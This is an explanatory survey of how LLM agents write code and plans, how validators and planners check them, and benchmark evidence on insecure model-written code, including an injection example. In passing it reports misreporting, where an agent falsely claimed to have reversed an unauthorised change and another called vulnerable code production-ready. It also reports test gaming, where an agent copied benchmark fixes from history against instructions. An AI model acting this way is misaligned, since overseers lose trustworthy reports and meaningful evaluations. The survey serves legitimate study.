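# Hallucination and unverifiability when language models write the code and plans of agent systems

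## What does it mean to let a language model write an agent system's code and plans?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large body of text to produce more text, piece by piece. Programs and plans are text too, so an LLM can write them. Many companies now connect an LLM to tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or a web browser, which it uses to act over many steps. An LLM with such tools is called an agent. In some agent systems, a person or a separate program checks what the model has written before the code runs or the plan starts. In others, the code runs and the plan starts as soon as the model finishes writing. Specialists in software security, automated planning and AI governance have each examined how often errors get through when there is no such check, where the errors come from, and whether anyone can find them afterwards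 or explain them to a regulator, though mostly in their own field's terms.

### Sampling

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the request is c and the output consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

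P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a half-written Python script ends with the word "import", which loads a library. The network might give a probability of 0.5 to the name of one popular library, 0.2 to another, and tiny shares to thousands of other tokens, some of which begin the name of a library that nobody ever published. Nothing in the draw consults a list of existing libraries. Nor does the finished script show which words were close calls, since a token with a probability of 0.05 looks the same on the page as one with 0.99. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and at zero the software simply takes the most probable token each time. That removes the dice, but the most probable token can still be a wrong one. (Sampling also makes outputs hard to reproduce, which becomes a problem for auditors.)

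### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets an LLM act on a computer. The software assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the machine and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model and samples a response, which is either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as the shell and a command that lists the files in a folder. The software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can include hundreds of tool calls for one request, and it ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

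Many current models also write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the answer or tool call. Codex keeps this reasoning in the history as a readable summary and an encrypted block. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per query. When the history nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, which may omit a rule from early in the conversation.

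A coding agent's main product is usually the files it has changed, and its closing message ("I added the file you asked for") only reports on them. The model samples that report the same way it samples the code, so either can be wrong when the other is right.

### An invented example: the lender

A fictional consumer lender wants to bring its customers' credit limits into line with new risk scores. Its agent has a shell, a test database of made-up customers, a password for the live database, and access to the ticket system where staff record approvals. An employee asks the agent to write the script that changes the limits and to plan the rollout. The lender requires two different employees to approve every cut in a customer's limit, and it forbids the agent to access live data until the script has passed its tests.

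A plan that follows both rules has five steps: write the script, test it on the made-up customers, read the live data and list the proposed changes, collect the second approvals for the cuts, and store the new limits.

### Who decides the next step

Orchestration means deciding which step, tool or agent comes next in a task, and with what inputs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the path in code, from agents, in which the LLM directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes a similar distinction and does not count a chatbot as an agent if the model has no control over the workflow. Larger systems contain several agents. A manager model may call specialised agents as tools, or agents may hand the task to one another, in which case each handoff is also a tool call that a model samples.

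In pure LLM generation, a system runs the model's code or plan without first putting it through an independent, rule-based check. At the lender, the model would write the script, judge whether its own tests sufficed, and open the live database whenever it generated a command to do so. The two rules would exist only as sentences in the prompt. Adding a second LLM to review the first would still be pure LLM generation, because the reviewer's verdict is also a sample. A sandbox, which confines commands to certain files and network addresses, is a kind of fixed rule. It could keep the script away from the live database, but it cannot determine whether the new limits are right. It may also cover less than users expect. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

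In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to this arrangement on principle, arguing that asking a model what to do next means sampling a program's control flow, and a sample can go wrong where an ordinary loop cannot. Their example is a request to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. Three lines of code visit every page exactly once, but a model directing the same job may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, so 99% reliability per step gives about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a failure.

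The arithmetic is right, but it makes the strong assumption that errors are independent and never repaired. An agent receives the result of each tool call and can correct its mistakes, which is why Anthropic emphasizes feedback from the environment at every step. Whether agents correct errors as fast as they make them is an empirical question. Qi and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks with a known structure, and they do not dispute that the model may be the better orchestrator for open-ended research or brainstorming.

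### Designs with a check between model and action

One alternative is to let the model propose a plan or program and have a validator check it before it runs. A validator is a program that uses fixed rules to check a proposal against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the plan or program must and must not do. "No limit goes down unless the ticket system holds approvals of that cut from two different employees" comes close to a specification, while "Be careful with cuts" is too vague to be one. The lender's validator might read the rollout plan as a list of steps and reject it if any step that touches live data comes before the step that records passed tests.

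Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, works this out for data-processing jobs. The model may only pick building blocks from a fixed registry, connect them and fill in their parameters. A validator then runs seven checks:

- every block exists in the registry;
- every connection joins blocks that the plan lists;
- the types of data match across each connection;
- the plan contains no cycle;
- no block stands unconnected;
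- every block after the first has exactly one input;
- every required parameter is present.

A compiler assembles the program only after validation, using templates that a person wrote in advance. The validator rejects any invented building block, but it can let a wrong filter condition through because it checks only that a condition exists, not what it selects. At the lender, a plan that cuts the limits of everyone with a *good* score would pass all seven checks.

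PlanCompiler makes one attempt and stops if the plan fails. Other systems send the objections back to the model so it can try again. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) named this approach LLM-Modulo. The LLM proposes plans, and external critics check them. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Hallucination-Free Requirements Reuse* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it claims that existing agent frameworks have no deterministic constraint checker in the generation loop, though the claim fits Qi and colleagues' description of the most widely used frameworks.

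A model can do even less and only translate the request into a formal language, leaving a solver, a search program with no language model in it, to find the plan. The usual language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes), and a problem file states the starting situation and the goal. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a plan as a sequence of actions in which the first action's preconditions hold in the starting state, each later action's preconditions hold in the state left by the previous action, and the goal holds at the end. If the lender's domain file gives the action "open live database" the precondition "tests passed", the solver cannot return a plan that breaks the rule on live data. Researchers also use other target languages.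 *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) includes linear temporal logic, which suits rules about order in time, and formulas for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic.

The model can then make mistakes in the translation. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to translate a puzzle about stacked blocks without showing it an example, the file looked correct but contained a made-up term, "empty", and left out the fact that one block stood on the table. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a file that the solver could use. In their system, a human expert writes the domain file, so the model doesn't write the rules of the world. When the model writes the rules too, an omission can go unnoticed. If the lender's translation drops the second approval, the solver will return a shorter, four-step plan that is formally correct. *PDDLCoder*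 (2026) notes that a solvable formal model does not establish that the plan does what the user asked for.

Many systems mix these designs. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), an LLM condenses a robot's instruction into a specification and writes code to match. A solver then checks the code against the specification before further validation. The solver follows fixed rules, but an LLM generated both the specification and the code.

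### What a guarantee covers

A method is sound if it never accepts or returns a wrong answer, so a validator that rejects every plan is sound but useless. A method is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. The lender's five steps have only 120 possible orderings, so a program that tries them all is complete for that ordering problem. Liu and colleagues say most classical planners are both sound and complete. According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), an LLM-Modulo system's soundness comes from its critics, while its completeness depends on whether the LLM can generate the right candidate. A lender's system could therefore reject every bad plan and still fail to produce a good one.

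Pure LLM generation provides neither guarantee, though its output may still be right most of the time. Both guarantees are also relative to the specification. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) note in *Training the Orchestrator* that the assurances of classical planning begin only once the task is in PDDL, which somebody has to write. How much formal checkers achieve in practice is a separate, empirical question.

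Planning researchers and safety engineers use the word "validation" differently. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), follows the engineers' usage, in which validation means checking whether the specification itself serves users and society, and verification means checking whether the system meets the specification. A planning researcher's validator does what an engineer would call verification, so it cannot detect that the lender's rules are bad.

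### Hallucination, and three failures that are something else

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or refers to something that does not exist, presented with no sign of doubt. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) applies it to errors of knowledge and to code that departs from what the user wanted. Its examples include a script that writes to a folder without checking that the folder exists. Under this broad definition, almost any bug is a hallucination and the term no longer helps identify the fix, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of failure.

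One kind of failure is a false belief about the world, meaning a false assumption in the code, the plan or the report. The lender's script might load a software package that is not in the public registry (a package hallucination), or the plan might call a tool that the agent does not have (a tool hallucination). A report on finished work can also be false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. Checking against the world exposes this kind of failure but not its cause, because the same false statement can come from incompetence or dishonesty. Singapore AISI distinguishes the two: an incompetent system has formed no accurate assessment of the facts, while a dishonest one contradicts the assessment it has formed.

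Code can lack a safeguard without containing a false statement. Suppose the lender's script takes a customer's name from a web form and pastes it directly into a database command. The script works for ordinary names, but someone who types a fragment of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection. A flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not permit is a vulnerability, and tests that only check whether the program does its job tend to miss it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* includes an incident in which an agent introduced 16 high-severity vulnerabilities and then presented the code as ready for production.

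A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan or action must satisfy, whatever the goal. The lender requires a second approval for each cut to a limit, so its agent breaks a constraint if it lowers three hundred limits with one approval each, even if the script is secure and every new limit is correct. Comparing the record of actions with the rule reveals the violation. A false assumption can cause such a violation, for example if the script relies on the live database to block any cut without a second approval and the database does not. The agent can also break the rule when the prompt states it fully and accurately, and then there is no false assumption to correct.

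An output can be correct even if nobody can check it. The lender's script might compute each new limit from forty weighted factors, though no one at the lender ever wrote down what a correct limit would be. A reviewer could read every line and still have nothing to compare the result with. Sometimes the code itself is hard to check. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* has a category for needlessly dense logic that evades verification tools. In other cases the evidence is missing, for example because the agent kept no record of which data it read. A better model would make fewer mistakes in the forty factors, but the lender still couldn't confirm its answer to a customer who asked why her limit fell.

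## How often is model-written code insecure?

A missing safeguard is easier to count than most of the failures just described, because a tester can attack the finished program and see what happens. Suppose the lender's staff look up credit limits through a web form, and the agent wrote the search. In Python, SQL injection needs only two careless lines:

```python
name = request.form["name"]
db.execute("SELECT credit_limit FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
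```

For the name Maria Lopez, the database finds her and returns her limit. But someone can type `x' OR '1'='1` into the form. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then looks for customers whose name is x or for whom 1 equals 1, which is everyone, and it returns every limit in the table. The fix is to send the command and the name separately:

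```python
db.execute("SELECT credit_limit FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats everything in the second slot as a name, including any quotation marks. Both versions pass a test that looks up Maria Lopez, but one that looks up O'Brien would crash the first version. SQL injection is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types, and most researchers use its categories to state which flaws they looked for.

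In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for tasks involving high-risk weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure before evaluating 32 later models.

### Single functions

For those measurements, Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. In each task, the model completes a function in a partial source file, where a comment describes what the function should do but does not mention security. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. Each model attempted each task 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. Among the newest flagship models of seven developers, the share of attempts that worked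 but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The failures are concentrated in a few types of weakness. Almost every model, old or new, produces code that is open to log injection. The program puts a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. At the lender, an attacker could add a false record of who looked up which customer.

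The programming language matters too. When a task required checking a cryptographic signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires code to name the permitted algorithm before it decodes a signed token, so almost every Python program named one. In Go, the models often omitted this step.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) added 11 models to a test series that now covers more than 100. The series uses 80 coding tasks, and the prompts don't mention security. The average security pass rate is 56%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode has a commercial interest in a bad result because it sells code scanning, and its press release for the report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several of its own products as the remedy. According to the release,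 nearly all the code compiled, but this is a weaker requirement than passing CWEval's functional tests, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

Pass rates in Veracode's tests vary widely around the average. Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, gives mean pass rates of about 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptographic algorithms, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. Cross-site scripting happens when a web page displays one user's text without neutralising it, and another user's browser runs a program hidden in that text. A model that writes the lender's database query correctly may therefore still display the customer's name unsafely on the results page.

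### Whole applications under attack

BaxBench has models write larger programs. Each is the server side of a web application, which stores the data and answers requests. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, and a model implements each one in 14 programming frameworks. Testers start the program in an isolated environment, send it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attack it through the same interface. They can also inspect the files and the database afterwards to see whether an attack succeeded.

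The security scores are upper bounds, because a program can withstand every attack in a test and still have a flaw. These bounds can be loose. For *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write new attacks for BaxBench's scenarios. Their software kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. On the same programs, the new attacks exposed more than twice as many insecure solutions as the attacks written by human experts. The researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one that wrongly reported a flaw, so most of the additional programs it flagged as insecure probably were. The new attacks can miss flaws too, since they mostly did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

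Von Arx and colleagues also used the method to create AutoBaxBench, with 40 new scenarios. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, did best on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Worked | Worked and withstood the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, all scenarios | 83% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, ten hardest scenarios | 83% | 25% |

By these figures, attackers could exploit about a quarter of the model's working programs on BaxBench and more than half on AutoBaxBench. The newer benchmark has both longer specifications and more thorough attacks, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, and later models have improved considerably on SusVibes, a harder kind of test.

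### New features in real projects

A coding agent usually works on software that already exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes to test this, with 186 feature requests from open-source Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code. The tasks cover 79 CWE types. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent in ordinary language and accepting the code with little review.)

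To make a task, the researchers found a change in which a project's developers fixed a vulnerability. They took the version before the fix, used an LLM to delete the insecure feature, and had the LLM write a request for that feature. The agent gets the request and the project, and it can run code and revise its work. Human-written tests then check whether the feature works and, separately, whether it has the vulnerability.

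Of the combinations tested, the agent framework SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working features. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in Django, a widely used web framework. Its version worked, but returned early when an account had no usable password, without doing the usual calculation. An attacker can measure the difference in response times to find out which usernames exist.

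SusVibes measures how often agents write insecure code for 186 features that human programmers first wrote insecurely, so its numbers are not a general rate of insecure code. A task qualified only if the original human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, which means the original programmers score zero on security. Compagna (2026) overlooks this selection in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, which claims that more than 80% of LLM-generated code in realistic settings introduces vulnerabilities.

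The share of code without security warnings can vary severalfold with the choice of tasks, even for the same models. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) selected its tasks to provoke flaws. The researchers kept only tasks that a very small model could solve and on which another model's code triggered a security scanner. Two other small models produced code without scanner warnings on 5% and 10% of these tasks, compared with 27% and 30% of the tasks that the researchers had rejected as too hard.

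### Newer agents on SusVibes

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, runs a public leaderboard on an extended version of SusVibes. It prompts the agent to follow good security practice but does not tell it that the task involves a known vulnerability. In April 2026 Compagna concluded from the results that agents were getting better at writing working code but not secure code. That conclusion no longer held by September, when Haynes (2026) published further figures in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The table combines those figures with some of Compagna's from April. The last column is the share of working solutions that were also secure.

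| Agent and model | Published | Worked | Worked and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | April | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | April | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
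| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The best secure score more than doubled between the two dates. The last column rose too, so the gain did not come only from more working code. But more than half of the best agent's working solutions were still exploitable. Haynes counts 156 working solutions from Fable 5.1, of which 67 were secure, and points out that a reviewer has to read all 156 to find the secure ones. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, he estimates that the review would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for running the model.

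Small differences in the table mean little. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9%, which differs from Haynes's figure by a single solution. A later edition of the Endor Labs leaderboard raises the score of Opus 4.6 in Cursor from 7.8% to 11.2%, so rescoring may account for a few points of the change since April.

A more serious problem is that the repairs are public. Developers made some of them years ago, and the benchmark's copies of the projects included their change history. SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 looked up the repair in that history in 163 of 200 tasks, although the prompt told it not to. Endor Labs now searches each run for signs that an agent copied the repair or recalled it from training, and removes confirmed cases from the score. It found 38 such cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra, whose sandbox blocked most ways of finding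 the repairs. Any recalled repair that the search misses would make a model look more careful than it is.

### Asking for secure code

If models simply overlook security, reminding them ought to help. Zhao and colleagues had already put a general reminder in the prompt for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, and they tried two stronger hints:

| Prompt | Worked | Worked and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
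| Agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Picking from a list of weaknesses lowered functional correctness by 7 points. Naming the actual weakness lowered it by less than 2 points and helped security slightly more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent focused on security may neglect other requirements.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 186 tasks, the last row amounts to about three fewer working solutions and six more secure ones. Endor Labs repeated one of the original experiments on an earlier 200-task version of SusVibes. SWE-agent with the same model solved 55% of the tasks, compared with the 61% Zhao and colleagues had reported. That difference, with no change to the prompt, is nearly as large as the drop attributed to the list. The low secure scores are harder to dismiss, because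 even an agent that was given the type of weakness in advance avoided it in only a minority of its working solutions.

Repairing code that a scanner has flagged can also break it. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had their two small models rewrite any program that the scanner flagged. The share of programs without warnings rose from below 10% to between 50% and 60%, but the share that worked fell by about half. The share that both worked and had no warnings rose from 3% to 18% for one model and from 2% to 26% for the other, so the repairs helped on balance, but much less than the scanner's results alone would suggest.

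### Compared with human programmers

To find out whether models write less secure code than people do, researchers would have to give both the same tasks, chosen without regard to who had failed them. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) summarises a study by Chong and colleagues that comes fairly close. They compared C programs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with human solutions. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to exercises from the practice site LeetCode and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms. The model often left out checks that keep a program from reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for it.

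Those differences are modest, and static analysers are imprecise. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the SecurityEval team, which built another benchmark, checked Copilot's code for specific weaknesses. An analyser found them in 18% of the samples, while people reading the same code found them in 74%.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, describes two other comparisons. Asare and colleagues gave Copilot situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the repaired version, though less consistently than a human developer would. The comparison favors Copilot because the researchers picked only cases in which the humans went wrong. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, participants who had an AI assistant produced significantly less secure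 programs than those who worked without one, yet more of them thought their code was safe. That study did not select for human failures, but it measured people working with an early assistant, not an agent working alone.

Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that earlier benchmarks could not support a fair comparison with humans because they did not recreate the situations in which developers introduce flaws. Their own 105 tasks, again in C and C++, recreate those situations. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that even the best agent produced few solutions to these tasks that were both correct and secure. But human developers had introduced a flaw in every one of these situations, so the benchmark can show how often agents repeat human mistakes, not whether agents make more mistakes than humans on ordinary work.

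### Are newer models safer?

Veracode says in its press release that the security of model-written code has stalled. The average pass rate in its tests is 56%, virtually the same as a year earlier. Santos de Moura and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they follow successive models from the same developer. In all seven model families, the newest flagship produced more code that was both working and secure than the first flagship they tested.

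Both findings can be true, because an average over many models can stay flat while each developer's models improve, if weaker models keep joining the list. It is unclear which models Veracode's 56% describes. The press release gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. If every model belongs to one of those groups, the overall average must lie between 51% and 52%, so the 56% must come from a different selection. Veracode also published its report in July, before Endor Labs tested Fable 5.1 and Astra. The comparison within families is more useful for someone choosing between a developer's old model and its new one.

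The results show uneven progress, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes secure code far more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but it also writes working code far more often (94% of attempts, up from 69%), and the share of attempts that worked but were insecure barely changed. OpenAI made its large gain with GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow the gap further. The cheaper models in a family are sometimes as secure as the flagship, but in eight of the nine cases where Santos de Moura and colleagues found a significant difference, the cheaper model was worse. Models with openly downloadable weights did not do systematically worse than closed ones.

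Models have hardly improved on some weaknesses. Log injection is among the worst results in Veracode's tests and near the maximum failure rate in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined. Some newer models have also reintroduced flaws that their predecessors avoided. When a task involved searching a text, older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for the user's exact words. The newest ones write code that treats those words as a regular expression, a pattern language that allows much more flexible searches. This lets an attacker submit a pattern and a text that together keep the server too busy to serve anyone else.

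## Why do models write code whose flaws they can recognise?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of insecure model-written code: insecure examples in the training data, requests that don't mention security, training rewards based only on passing tests, and imitation of the code already in a project. All four could operate at once, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. Any explanation must also account for the finding that agents can often name the flaw in code they have just written.

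### Insecure examples in the training data

Pretraining adjusts a model until its probabilities match a large body of text, including a great deal of public code. If most public scripts build database commands by joining strings, the model will give joined strings a high probability. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) calls insecure public code the root cause of the problem. In its example, models were asked for a Python function that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. They wrote the secret key into the program and used ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible.

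This is plausible, but an example of bad code cannot show where the model learned to write it. A direct test would compare two models whose training text differed only in its share of insecure code.

Models also learn secure practices from public code, as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out. Livshits describes a technique in which researchers trained a short prefix for CodeGen, an early code model, without changing the network itself. The share of secure programs rose from 59% to 92%, so the model could probably already write most of the secure versions. Training data may explain why an insecure version is among the likely outputs, but not why the model produces it when it could also write a secure one.

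### Requests that leave security out

Suppose the lender's employee asks for a page that looks up a credit limit by name. The employee doesn't mention that a stranger must not be able to read the whole table, because they take that for granted. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined scripts that three AI platforms wrote for requests of this kind, worded as a non-expert might write them. Every script contained a vulnerability, including those that ran correctly.

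If the missing requirement matters, adding it to the prompt should help. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with and without it. The most detailed prompt listed the CWE types that a separate LLM considered likely for the task and gave standard advice on avoiding them.

| Prompt | CyberNative, six commercial models: programs rated safe | CWEval, six open-weight models: tasks with a working and secure program in ten attempts |
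|---|---|---|
| Task only | 21.8% | 49.7% |
| General request for secure code | 84.3% | 61.9% |
| Likely weaknesses listed | 95.4% | 69.6% |

The CyberNative column probably exaggerates the effect. Some of its tasks ask for something unsafe, such as copying a long string into a ten-character buffer with a C function that doesn't check lengths, so a model can fail by following the request. A small LLM also rated these programs without running them. CWEval's tests run the code, and the general request improved results there by about 12 points. The gain may be even smaller in large projects, since the stronger hints helped so little on SusVibes.

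### SecureForge

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless requests that elicit insecure code, and then for instructions that prevent it. An LLM turned entries in the CWE catalogue into realistic Python tasks and removed any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities. The model under test wrote code for each task, and the Semgrep scanner checked it. The researchers kept tasks whose code had triggered a warning and set 250 of them aside for the final evaluation.

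On those 250 tasks, leading models produced code with a warning 23% of the time on average, although the prompt asked for secure production code and mentioned the weaknesses to avoid. In 12.7% of cases, the code had a warning and also passed its functional tests. As with SusVibes, these are not general rates because of how the tasks were selected. The researchers' scan of 203 Python tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents is a better guide to ordinary use. In 22 of those tasks, the changed files had at least one new warning.

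Models wrote code with more flaws when the task did not mention the weakness than when it described it. Einstein and colleagues suspect that safety training covers requests that look malicious but not innocent ones. A simpler possibility is that describing the weakness prompts the model to avoid it.

To find instructions that work for many tasks, the researchers needed many more examples. Their software has an LLM reword a task x into a new task x′, and estimates the probability p that each version elicits flawed code. It then accepts the new version with probability

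min(1, p(x′) / p(x))

The method always accepts a rewording that elicits more flaws, and has a 50% chance of accepting one that elicits half as many. Each new version starts from the last accepted one, so the tasks drift away from the original but still elicit flaws. This produced 80,000 prompts. An LLM then read failed programs and the scanner's warnings, and repeatedly revised the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request.

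The optimised instructions reduced the rate of warnings by up to 48%, and the models passed about as many functional tests as before. The instructions also helped on the tasks from recorded sessions, which the researchers had not used in the optimisation. They did not help with missing authentication, perhaps because who may do what is decided in the overall design rather than in a single file.

Even at best, about half of the warnings remained. Semgrep supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the models may have learned partly to avoid what Semgrep detects. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that another scanner, CodeQL, missed about two-thirds of the known flaws in programs written for CWEval. The SecureForge experiments also covered only new Python code that a model wrote in a single turn.

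### Rewards for passing tests

After pretraining, developers adjust the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, software scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring programs more likely. The obvious score for code is the share of functional tests it passes. Le and colleagues use a reward with a second term for security:

r = (1 − λ) × r_func + λ × r_sec

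Here r_func is the share of functional tests passed, r_sec is the security score, and λ is the weight on security. If the only functional test looks up Maria Lopez, both versions of the lender's customer search pass it. If λ is 0, both earn a reward of 1, so training does not favor the safe one. If λ is 0.5 and the security check catches the injection, the unsafe version earns 0.5 and the safe one still earns 1.

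Agents' scores are consistent with training that rewards only passing tests. In Le and colleagues' runs on SusVibes, GPT-5.4 in the agent framework OpenCode met the functional criterion on 93% of tasks and the security criterion on 28%. But a model that copied insecure habits from its training data could produce the same gap. Researchers have also mostly judged generated code by whether it works, according to *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025).

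Training experiments are more informative. Le and colleagues trained two small open-weight models with several rewards. Functional tests always supplied half of the reward, and only the security half varied. For the larger model, the share of programs that were both working and secure on hidden tests was:

- 57% when the security score came from a static analyser;
- 55% when it came from a model trained to score code security;
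- 69% when it came from attacks on the running program.

The choice of reward therefore affects how secure the code is. But with the smaller model, the rewards based on the analyser and on the scoring model kept rising in training while the share of working, secure programs eventually fell. Le and colleagues did not train a model on functional tests alone, so their results do not show how much insecurity such training causes.

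A reward for security alone would not work either. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out that an empty program is always "safe". Its training method therefore also rewards code that keeps roughly the length and structure of a reference program, instead of testing whether it works, because writing thorough tests for a large and varied set of tasks would take too much work.

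### Imitation of the surrounding code

Imitation is the best-supported cause, because researchers can test it by changing the code around a task and keeping everything else the same. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did this in two settings.

The first setting had 96 tasks, made from 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios in four programming frameworks. For each task, the agent had to write a new web application in a project that already contained up to five others. The new application did not depend on them, and the prompt did not mention them. In one version of the project, the existing applications had types of flaw that the new one could also have. In a second version, the researchers had repaired those flaws. A third version had no other applications. Both the flawed and the repaired applications passed their functional tests.

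For the second setting, the researchers built 20 matched pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg. They started from memory-safety flaws that developers had repaired within a single function, cut out the code around the repair, and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the relevant safety check. The researchers then compiled the project and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

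One of these tasks, in the smart-card library OpenSC, was to append a two-byte identifier to a file path. Another file in the library did a similar job, and GPT-5.6 Sol included a check of the available length only when that file had one. Without the check, the attack worked.

Sun and colleagues tested Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in both settings. For the C and C++ tasks, they added two models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the web applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of results that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with having no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share by 4.4 points. In the C and C++ projects, all five models did much worse in insecure surroundings than in secure ones, by 35.4 points on average. GPT-5.6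 Sol fell from 91% to 42%.

The 3.4 and the 35.4 are not directly comparable, because the first compares insecure neighbouring code with none and the second compares it with secure code. For the web applications, the gap between secure and insecure neighbours was 7.8 points, still much smaller than 35.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the C and C++ tasks to the agent having to work with the surrounding code. They selected those tasks because the project contained a close match for the missing code, so an average programming task might show a smaller effect. The functional check was also weak, since a C or C++ solution only had to compile.

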